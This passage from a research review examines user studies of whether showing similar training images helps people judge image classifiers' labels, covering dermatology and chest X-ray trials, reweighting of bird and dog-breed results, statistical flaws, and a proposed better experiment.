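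To test the result, they recruited about 30 people for each version of the butterfly display and used the same set-up for the X-rays. Participants had no medical training. They saw an image with one example from each of the two classes and decided which class the image belonged to. They never saw the network's answer. One version showed the nearest examples by ordinary features, another showed the nearest by the new features, and a third showed random examples. Two further versions favoured the network's answer by showing the nearest example from the predicted class and the farthest from the other class.

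| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one per class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest, ordinary features | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest, human-aligned features | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Favouring the network's answer, ordinary features | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Favouring the network's answer, human-aligned features | 97.8% | 90.0% |

With ordinary features, the nearest butterfly and moth examples were worse than random ones, and the nearest X-rays were no better than random. With human-aligned features, people's accuracy rose by about 35 points for butterflies and moths and 15 points for X-rays. Changing the examples never had nearly as large an effect in the bird studies, but those studies asked people to check a label among 200 species rather than choose between two classes.

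When asked directly which image looked more like the input, people chose the new method's example from the predicted class only 53% of the time for butterflies and moths and 52% for X-rays, not significantly different from chance. If the two methods' examples from the predicted class looked about equally similar to the input, most of the improvement probably came from the example of the other class. With ordinary features, that example may often have looked just as much like the input, so people had no reason to choose one over the other.

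Liu and colleagues used drawings of fictional insects and a simulated user to test whether the workers' judgements helped only by giving the network more information about the labels. When the network learned from comparisons between two images of the same class, which can't reveal the label, the simulated user was right 96.0% of the time. When the comparisons were derived only from the labels, it was right 72.3% of the time, less often than with ordinary features (89.7%). In the simulation, at least, the benefit came from similarity as the user perceived it.

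The user study measures how well people label images themselves and provides little evidence about whether they would catch the network's errors. The ordinary networks were right on more than 97% of the images, so there were hardly any errors to catch. People with the human-aligned examples still did worse than those networks, especially on X-rays. The study also had no group without examples.

The displays that favoured the network's answer gave the best results for the same reason. When the network is right, they make the correct class look more similar to the image than it is. When it is wrong, they pair the most similar image from the wrong class with the least similar one from the true class, so an untrained user would have almost no chance of choosing correctly. Liu and colleagues used these displays only to compare features and advise against using them in practice. Even in an ordinary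 search within the predicted class, human-aligned features could find examples that look more convincing whether or not the label is right.

### Similar images of skin lesions

Doctors know what to look for in an image, so examples could help them in difficult cases where a lay user would see no difference. The largest test is *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020). It had 302 participants from 41 countries, including 169 qualified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. Each participant chose one of seven diagnoses for pictures of skin lesions, first alone and then with one of four kinds of support.

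One kind showed the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, and another gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant. A third showed how often other people had chosen each diagnosis. The fourth showed similar images with known diagnoses, using the four nearest training images from each of the seven classes. Participants could enlarge any of these images.

Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when participants saw the network's probabilities, but did not improve when they saw similar images. Participants took 16.5 seconds on average with similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities and 5.6 seconds with no support. They also enlarged fewer of the images as the test went on. Tschandl and colleagues think the display was too demanding because users had to work out a diagnosis from many small resemblances.

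*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reports a very different result from the same collection of images. Nine doctors from a clinic in Zurich, one expert and eight residents, each diagnosed 100 lesions. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same lesions again with the six most similar images and their diagnoses. Their average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%, and all nine improved.

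The doctors corrected 224 of their 340 mistakes and changed only 20 right answers to wrong ones. They missed 14 of the 64 melanomas, down from 21, and mistook other lesions for melanoma 81 times, down from 171. Their confidence rose by 0.68 points on a five-point scale for correct diagnoses but by only 0.18 points for incorrect ones, so it became a better guide to whether they were right.

A difference between the two displays could explain much of this. Tschandl and colleagues always showed four images from each class, so users couldn't infer a diagnosis from the number of images in each class. Gassner and colleagues showed the six nearest images from the whole collection, whatever their class, so if five of the six were moles, the display in effect gave the answer "mole". A majority vote among the six images was right 89.2% of the time, according to the paper, which is better than the doctors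 did when shown the same images. Only two of the nine doctors beat the vote on their own set of lesions. It may be fairer to compare this display with the network's probabilities, which also helped in the larger study.

Almost 80% of the Zurich test images were moles, so a doctor who answered "mole" every time would have scored well above what the nine doctors achieved alone. The doctors could have learned from the labels on the similar images that most of the lesions were harmless, even if they never compared the pictures. They could not have learned this in the larger study, where each batch contained four lesions of every kind. The Zurich study also had no group that repeated the test without support, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the lesions a second time.

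The doctors may also have followed the vote when it was wrong. They abandoned 20 right answers, and in 12 of those cases their new answer matched the majority of the similar images. The paper doesn't report how the doctors did on all the lesions where the vote was wrong, so we can't calculate their over-reliance.

### Less experienced doctors

Tschandl and colleagues could examine experience in detail only for the network's probabilities. Participants with less than a year's experience changed their first diagnosis in 26.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for those with more than ten years. Less experienced participants also gained more, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.18). Experts gained when they were unsure of their first diagnosis, but not when they were confident.

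Participants' readiness to change their minds hurt them when the advice was wrong. In a second study with 155 participants, the researchers altered the probabilities so that a wrong diagnosis ranked first. Instead of a typical gain of 9.5 percentage points, there was a loss of 6.3 points, and experts were affected as well as beginners. The researchers did not repeat this test with similar images, so it doesn't show whether such images would have helped people spot the false diagnoses or made the diagnoses more believable.

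The same paper describes another way to help beginners. Heatmaps had suggested that the network used the skin around a lesion to diagnose actinic keratosis, a growth caused by long exposure to the sun. The researchers taught 189 medical students to look for sun damage in that skin, and the share of these growths they recognised rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. The teaching gave them some of the knowledge that novices lack when they look at similar images. The study did not compare it with showing the students examples, and practice may explain part of the improvement.

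### A typical case or a marked region

An online experiment in 2022 compared examples directly with marked regions. In it, 220 physicians in the United States (132 radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine) each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Each physician received six correct suggestions and two wrong ones. One group saw boxes around the regions that supported the suggested diagnosis. The other saw the X-ray next to a typical example of that diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

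When the AI's advice was right, physicians shown boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown a typical example. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively, which is not a significant difference. At these rates, if the advice were right 75% of the time, physicians would be correct 75.5% of the time with boxes and 70.5% with examples, compared with 75% if they always followed the AI.

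The boxes helped radiologists most when the AI reported low confidence, and other physicians most when it reported high confidence. Physicians who saw boxes also spent about four seconds less on the advice and agreed with it more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers treat this speed as a sign that physicians trusted the advice without checking it. But physicians' ratings of how useful the advice was did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so here too the ratings did not reflect a difference in behaviour.

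This is weak evidence against similar images. Each physician saw only one example, which radiologists had chosen as a typical case of the diagnosis without a network computing any similarity, so it was closer to a prototype than to a similar example. All advice came with an explanation, so we can't tell whether the example made physicians better or worse at using the advice. The results do suggest that a single example of the suggested diagnosis does little to keep even professionals from accepting a wrong one.

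### What the reviews count as examples

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) take a much more favourable view in their review of 51 studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* They concluded that example-based explanations had the most consistently positive results, whereas clinicians often liked heatmaps but seldom made better diagnoses with them in the better studies.

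The review counts 11 studies as example-based, but the term covers very different displays. Its table of methods and its text suggest the following breakdown:

| Kind of explanation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals, mostly images altered to change the network's answer | 5 |
| Training images traced with influence functions | 2 |
| Image parts matched to prototypes by ProtoPNet | 2 |
| Prototypes combined with concepts | 1 |
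| Similar past cases | 1 |

So only one of the 11 studies clearly tested what a similar-example explanation shows. The two that used influence functions also traced answers to real training images, but an influential image doesn't have to look like the input.

The review's strongest evidence comes from a study of generated images, in which 118 people saw either counterfactuals or one of two kinds of heatmap. The people who saw counterfactuals gave higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and understanding. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were not medical experts, although the review is about clinicians. A counterfactual X-ray shows the same patient's lungs with the signs of disease added or removed, which directs attention to those signs. A similar X-ray from another patient differs in many other ways, so the user has to decide which differences matter.

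The one study of similar cases, by Cabitza and colleagues in 2024, showed past cases to 16 readers for comparison instead of marking regions of the image for them. According to Ud Din and colleagues, accuracy rose significantly from 78.8% to 80.9%, specialists benefited most clearly, and the readers did not become complacent. The gain is about one more correct diagnosis in 48. A larger benefit for specialists would fit the idea that examples work best for people who know which differences matter, but a single group of 16 readers is too small to settle it.

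The review also has little evidence on wrong advice. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer when the AI was wrong, and two reported a benefit. Both came from Cabitza's group; one was the study of similar cases, and the other gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. In a third study, explanations with prototypes and named features made six clinicians more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result among the failures of heatmaps, although their table lists the study under example-based methods. Counting it there would make the record of example-based explanations look less consistent.

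Ud Din and colleagues also rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, mostly because few clinicians took part. Ten or fewer clinicians participated in 33 of the 51 studies.

Reviews that cover all kinds of explanation find no clear benefit. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. The effects on trust were also mixed, but in some studies explanations had the desired effect of lowering clinicians' trust specifically when the advice was wrong.

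*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and in two the effect depended on the explanation. One of those two asked 41 medical practitioners to judge recommendations about chemotherapy, using tables of data instead of images. The practitioners found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than other explanations. But explanations in general made them more willing to accept the AI's recommendations without helping them to recognise the wrong ones. Similar images had much the same effect on lay users in several of the bird studies.

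Clinicians may also gain nothing from an explanation when the AI's answer has already given them most of the help, as happened with the prototype explanations in the fetal-ultrasound study. Those clinicians were estimating a number, so they could move part of the way towards the model's answer without accepting or rejecting it. A similar image might matter more when a doctor has to choose between two diagnoses, but few researchers have tested this. *Deep Prototype Learning* examined 101 papers on prototype methods in medical imaging in detail. Only 26 offered explanations based on cases or parts of images, and only four of those tested whether the explanations reflected how the model had reached its answer.

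## Problems with the experiments

The share of test labels that are wrong can affect whether similar images seem to help people. In most of the accept-or-reject experiments, the researchers made about half or more of the labels wrong, although a good classifier may err on only one picture in ten. Changing that share can reverse the ranking of two explanations even if every user gives the same answers.

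### One set of answers, two rankings

In a 2021 study of dog breeds by Nguyen and colleagues, whether users did better with similar images or with only a confidence score depended on the mix of test pictures. Two thirds of the labels in the test were wrong, and users with similar images were 57.20% accurate, compared with 61.71% for users with only the confidence score. The researchers then excluded the adversarial pictures and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs among ordinary dog photographs. With this weighting, users with similar images were the most accurate group, at 82.88%, and every other group scored below the 81.14% that the researchers report for the classifier alone.

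The reversal comes mostly from one kind of picture, those that the network labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8. Users with similar images accepted 97.46% of these labels, compared with 86.67% for users with only the score. Such pictures made up one ninth of the test but 70.93% of the natural mix, so the same advantage of 10.79 points counts very differently:

in the test: 0.111 × 10.79 ≈ 1.2 points

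in the natural mix: 0.7093 × 10.79 ≈ 7.7 points

The users with similar images also rejected fewer of the wrong labels at every confidence level. Missing these errors outweighed their gains in the test, where wrong labels outnumbered correct ones by two to one. It matters less with ordinary photographs, where wrong labels are rarer. Similar images therefore did better for sorting everyday dog photographs and worse for searching a batch full of errors.

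The lead over the classifier alone is less secure. The classifier's 81.14% comes from a rule that accepts any label with a confidence of at least 0.5, whereas accepting every label would give about 77%. The researchers chose the 0.5 threshold because it worked best on the same pictures, which slightly inflates the classifier's figure. But another difference puts the classifier at a disadvantage. The users' figure leaves out pictures with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, more than a fifth of the total, while the classifier's figure includes them.

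The published tables allow a rough correction. By definition, the rule is right on every "easy" picture and wrong on every "hard" one, and its accuracy at neighbouring thresholds implies that it is right on about 54% of the "medium" ones. On the mix used to score the users, the rule would therefore reach

0.7413 × 100% + 0.2019 × 54% + 0.0568 × 0% ≈ 85%

This figure, which Nguyen and colleagues do not report, is about two points above the score of users who saw similar images. The users' score is also imprecise, since 71% of it comes from roughly 120 answers to 50 pictures.

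### The bird study at the classifier's real accuracy

The same reweighting changes the practical advice from *PCNN*. In that experiment, about half the labels were wrong, and users did much better with one example from each of five probable species than with five examples of the predicted species. But the system that produced the labels was right 88.59% of the time on the full test set. Nguyen and colleagues did not calculate what their users would score at that rate. The table below gives those scores, which come from applying the accuracy formula to the published rates.

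| Classifier accuracy | Five examples of the predicted species | One from each of five species | Accepting every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.6% | 64.5% | 50.0% |
| 62.98% | 65.6% | 68.5% | 63.0% |
| 71% | 71.1% | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| 88.59% | 83.2% | 76.3% | 88.6% |

The second row uses the accuracy of a weaker bird classifier from the same paper. The contrasting examples work better than examples of the predicted species only when the classifier is right less than about 71% of the time. By coincidence, accepting every label without checking becomes better than using either kind of example at almost the same point. Examples of the predicted species are therefore hardly ever the best choice.

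This calculation assumes that the error rate does not affect the share of correct labels users accept or the share of wrong ones they reject. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, offer some support from another task. They analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either a strong or a weak language model, and estimated that people treated the advice nearly the same way in both cases. But users who know that few labels are wrong may well say Yes more often, which would bring all the figures in the last row closer together.

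Such an adjustment could hardly make the checking worthwhile. Users who saw the contrasting examples had a d′ of 0.82. Under the bell-curve model, the best threshold for that d′ gives an accuracy of 88.6%, practically the same as accepting every prediction. People who rarely see an error might also look less carefully, which would lower d′.

Accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. About 114 of every 1,000 labels from this system are wrong. At the published rates, users shown the contrasting examples would catch about 31 more of these errors than users shown examples of the predicted species, but would also reject about 99 more correct labels. The contrasting examples are therefore the better choice if missing an error does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a correct label (a false alarm). The threshold is nearly the same for preferring them to accepting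 every label. Someone listing garden birds may not mind missed errors that much, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is edible should accept three false alarms to avoid one missed error.

### Comparison groups that also saw examples

To find out whether similar images help, researchers need to compare people who see them with people who see no training images. Neither the 2021 heatmap comparison nor the 2022 study of marked matches did this. In both studies, every group saw training images of the predicted class at the start of each question, and "no explanation" meant no further examples.

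Both groups saw typical examples of the class in the introduction, which probably shrank any difference between them. Whether seeing a few typical lorikeets helps people reject a wrong label or misleads them, it affected the comparison group too. In the 2021 study, the introduction may have misled users about a photograph of an oddly shaped ladle. The network labelled it correctly, but the researchers suspected that users rejected the label at once because the ladles in the introduction looked so different. The similar images included another unusual ladle, so their apparent benefit may partly come from correcting a false impression the introduction gave. A group that saw only the class name and a written definition would show what effect the introductory images had.

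Another problem with the 2022 study is that its groups judged the labels of different classifiers, and the researchers drew 300 correct and 300 wrong labels separately for each one. On everyday objects, the group with no explanation caught the most errors, but those errors came from an ordinary network rather than a nearest-neighbour vote. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could have influenced accuracy. On birds, the bias may favour the explanations with marked parts. The most successful of these came from CHM-Corr, which was right on 83.27% of the bird pictures, compared with 85.83% for the ordinary network, and a weaker classifier probably makes more mistakes that a lay person can see. The groups also saw different kinds of confidence score, as the ordinary network reported a probability and the others a share of 20 votes.

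The solution is to use the same classifier, pictures and labels in every condition, and to change only what appears beside them. In the 2022 study, only the comparisons with and without boxes come close to this.

*PCNN* is better in this respect, because both groups judged labels from the same system, but the paper is unclear about whether users saw the system's confidence scores. According to its appendix, Nguyen and colleagues hid the scores to avoid bias, but the example screens in the same appendix show them, with messages such as "Sam guessed the Input image is Painted Bunting with 10% confidence". If users saw these scores, they may have caught some errors without any help from the examples. Since the screens for both groups include scores, this would affect how often users caught errors overall more than it would affect the difference between the groups.

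### Disputed labels

Researchers score users' answers by comparing the classifier's label with an official one, but some official labels are doubtful. In the 2021 study, one picture closely matched the nearest training image from the predicted class, but its official label was "missile", which the researchers considered mistaken. A user who noticed the match and accepted the predicted label was marked wrong.

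Counting defensible labels as errors makes people look worse at detecting errors than they are, and it lowers the scores of the explanations that work best. Suppose a fifth of the labels marked as wrong are defensible. If users reject 60% of the real errors and 10% of the defensible labels, their measured error detection is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. An explanation that convinced them to accept all the defensible labels would lower it to 48%, although their judgement would have improved.

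In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues switched from the original ImageNet labels to ImageNet-ReaL, a newer set of labels for the same pictures. ResNet-50, an ordinary network, was right 76.13% of the time by the old labels and 83.04% by the new ones. Its measured error rate fell by more than a quarter, partly because the new set leaves out pictures without an agreed label. They also removed test pictures that had duplicates in the training set, because a search for similar images could otherwise return the test picture itself with its official label.

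They applied no such filters to the bird pictures. Specialist collections also contain errors, though lay people find them harder to notice. In *PCNN*, for example, Nguyen and colleagues found identical photographs of cars with two different labels. Before a study, several experts could list every acceptable label for each picture without seeing the classifier's answer, and the researchers could drop the pictures on which the experts disagree.

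### Who takes part and who stays in

Most online studies exclude careless participants, and the method of exclusion can distort the comparison. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues mixed ten easy questions among the real ones and removed people who failed them. Each person had already been working with one kind of explanation, which also appeared with the easy questions, so the explanation could affect who was removed. If it made the easy questions easier, its group would keep weaker users that the other groups lost, and its average would look too low. If it confused people, its group would lose them, and its average would look too high. The published table of participants lists only those who qualified, so readers can't check whether the groups lost people at the same rate.

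In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues required a perfect score on a separate qualifying test, then removed anyone who scored 55% or less on the main test. Removing people by their main-test scores is riskier than using a qualifying test, because those most misled by an explanation are among the most likely to score low, and removing them makes the explanation look safer. The rule removed only six of the 360 people in the ImageNet part. The published counts for the bird part show no removals, although the reported averages and spreads suggest that about 25 people would have scored that low. Perhaps the researchers applied the rule only to ImageNet, or reported the bird count after the removals.

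Researchers can solve both problems by testing attention before they assign people to groups, using questions that show no explanations, and then analysing everyone who was assigned. Strict tests will still select unusually attentive people, so results from the general public would probably be worse.

Small groups also distort the results. In the 2021 ImageNet comparison, 34 people saw similar images and 30 saw only the confidence score, and the two groups' averages differed by 3.6 percentage points. A t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.05. The study would have needed about 60 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With half that number, studies often miss real effects, and the effects that reach significance tend to be overestimates. The groups of five and six machine-learning experts in the same study are far too small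 for a firm conclusion.

In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether they randomly assigned the volunteers from their university to the two displays. They report that their only formal quality control was to exclude people who did not finish all 30 questions. If volunteers knew which display the researchers had invented, they may have tried harder with it. Random assignment by computer and recruitment outside the university would remove that doubt.

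Results from lay people may also not apply to experts. Liu and colleagues used people without medical training to test examples for chest X-rays, and the large gains they found probably overstate what a radiologist would gain. They could also understate it, because an expert may notice something in a similar image that a lay person misses. Asking participants what they know is a poor substitute for recruiting experts. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues asked users before each question whether they already knew the class. On Dogs, users with similar images were 56.35% accurate for breeds they said they knew and 57.75% for breeds they said they didn't. A short skill test without explanations would show who can tell the classes apart.

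### Answers that are not independent

Thirty answers from one person resemble each other more than 30 answers from different people, because some users distrust nearly every label and others hardly any. In *PCNN*, users who saw examples of the predicted species rejected 22.28% of the wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of 15.02 points between users. If all of them had been equally likely to reject a wrong label, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 10 points.

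Treating all 525 answers as independent gives the average a standard error of 1.8 points, while treating the 33 users as the independent units gives 2.6 points. Assuming that the answers are independent would not favour either display, but it would make it too easy to find a significant difference.

Nguyen and colleagues avoided this in their main tests in 2021 by giving each user a single accuracy score. Their finer breakdowns do pool the answers, however. For the experts with GradCAM, the paper gives 70 right answers out of 104 on unaltered pictures, and all 104 came from five people. Their main tests also treat the pictures as if no others could have been chosen. Only about two users per group saw each picture, and another 450 pictures might have produced another ranking. A model that allows for both sources of variation would be safer:

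log-odds of a right answer = effect of the display + effect of the user + effect of the picture

Making many comparisons also raises the risk of false findings. The six groups in the 2022 study form 15 pairs for each collection of pictures. If the explanations had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. This is only a rough guide because the real tests share groups and so are not independent. Nguyen and colleagues mention no correction for multiple comparisons.

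The main result for birds would have been more convincing if the researchers had registered their planned comparisons before collecting data. T-tests on the published averages give p-values of about 0.013 for adding boxes to CHM-Corr's pictures and 0.010 for adding them to EMD-Corr's. Neither meets the strict threshold of 0.0033 for 15 tests, but both would meet the threshold of 0.025 that applies if the researchers had named these two comparisons in advance as the main ones.

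### Classifiers that have since improved

In all three studies by Nguyen's group, people saw labels from systems built on ResNets, a family of networks now about ten years old. The system in the 2021 study labeled 73.31% of ImageNet pictures correctly. In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues also ran their method with a newer design, a vision transformer, but no users judged its labels.

A better classifier makes fewer errors, so people can gain less by checking its answers. It probably also makes fewer obvious errors. In the 2021 study, users shown similar images were about twice as likely to catch an error that the network had made with low confidence as one it had made with high confidence. If better classifiers mainly eliminate the errors that are easier to catch, the published detection rates are too high for current systems. Results from language models are similar. In the data that Kong and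 colleagues analysed, the stronger model was more accurate alone than people were with its help.

It is harder to predict how well similar images would help people judge a newer network. Its feature space might group pictures that also look alike to people, or the closest matches might include even more convincing lookalikes from the wrong class. Repeating an old experiment on the same pictures with both an old and a current classifier would show which happens.

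### Multimodal models as participants

Recruiting hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to test whether AI models can take their place. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published user studies for 14 multimodal models, which accept both text and pictures. They tested whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The models included several versions of GPT and Claude and five with openly available weights.

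Agreement, measured by rank correlation, averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.88 across individual models. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Original study | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Willingness to watch a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Learning a rule from explained examples | 0.71 |
| Predicting incomes with an AI's advice | 0.67 |
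| Improving a diabetes classifier | 0.57 |
| Willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 |

None of the five studies included explanations of an image classifier. The only picture given to the models was a chart of patient data in the diabetes task. Everything else, including the explanations, was text or numbers.

The income task is the closest to this report's subject because it compared nearest neighbours with a list of how much each feature counted. People were most accurate with nearest neighbours, less accurate without any AI advice, and least accurate with the feature list. Only four of the 14 models reproduced that order exactly. Most of the others scored 0.5, which with three conditions means they swapped two adjacent ones. A random order would score 0.5 or more half the time. The comparison also mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the advice, because the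 condition without an explanation also had no advice.

A second version of that task used short biographies, and Kenny and colleagues left it out of their main results because the models already did well without help. Pictures of birds could cause the same problem, because a model that recognises terns can't imitate a person who has never looked closely at one. The experiments on similar images mostly study such people.

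Kenny and colleagues explain when a model will still rank two explanations correctly. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average scores with the two explanations, and ε₁ and ε₂ the amounts by which the model's scores differ from them. The order is safe if

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

The gaps between explanations in the image studies are small. In 2021, users scored 76.08% with similar images and 72.58% with GradCAM, a difference of 3.5 points. A hypothetical model that scored 97% with similar images and 98% with GradCAM would be off by 20.9 and 25.4 points. Because those errors differ by 4.5 points, more than the gap between the users' scores, the model would put the explanations in the wrong order. In the four adapted studies where the researchers could compare people's average scores, the models also tended to reproduce large differences in those scores more often than small ones.

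Running a model many times does not solve this. With 100 runs, the models recovered about 93% of their own pairwise rankings, but a model can be consistent and still differ from people. The researchers do not expect models to replace user studies. In research on similar images, a model could help find unclear instructions or choose between versions of a display before people see them. It can't yet show how often a person would accept a wrong label.

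### A better experiment

A single study of bird labels could avoid most of these faults. It would use one current classifier and a pool of several hundred pictures whose labels ornithologists had checked. Volunteers would first pass a short attention test without examples, and a computer would then assign each of them to one of six groups. Everyone would see the input, the predicted label and its confidence score, and the introduction would include no training images.

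| Group | What else the user sees | Compared with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | | |
| B | A heatmap | A | Whether a heatmap helps |
| C | Five random images of the predicted species | A | Whether examples of any kind help |
| D | The five nearest images of the predicted species | C | Whether choosing near examples helps or misleads |
| E | Only the nearest image of the predicted species | D | Whether the number of examples matters |
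| F | The nearest image from each of five probable species | E | Whether examples of other species help |

Each comparison after the first two changes only one thing, so the study could separate effects that *PCNN* combined. Each person would know from the start that the classifier is right about 89% of the time, and would judge 70 of its labels, eight of them wrong. If users vary as much as they did in *PCNN*, about 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in error detection, even with a strict correction for five planned comparisons. The study would need about 600 people in total, slightly fewer than took part in the 2022 study.

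A smaller experiment would repeat groups D and F with half the labels wrong. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates as before, researchers could reweight older studies with more confidence. Testing a separate sample of experienced birdwatchers, chosen by a skill test, would show whether the results apply to experts.

The main outcomes would be the share of correct labels that users accept and the share of wrong labels that they reject, with d′ calculated from both and trust ratings collected only afterwards. With both shares in print, a reader could work out the consequences for a classifier of any accuracy:

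cost per label = p × (correct labels rejected) × (cost of a false alarm) + (1 − p) × (wrong labels accepted) × (cost of a missed error)
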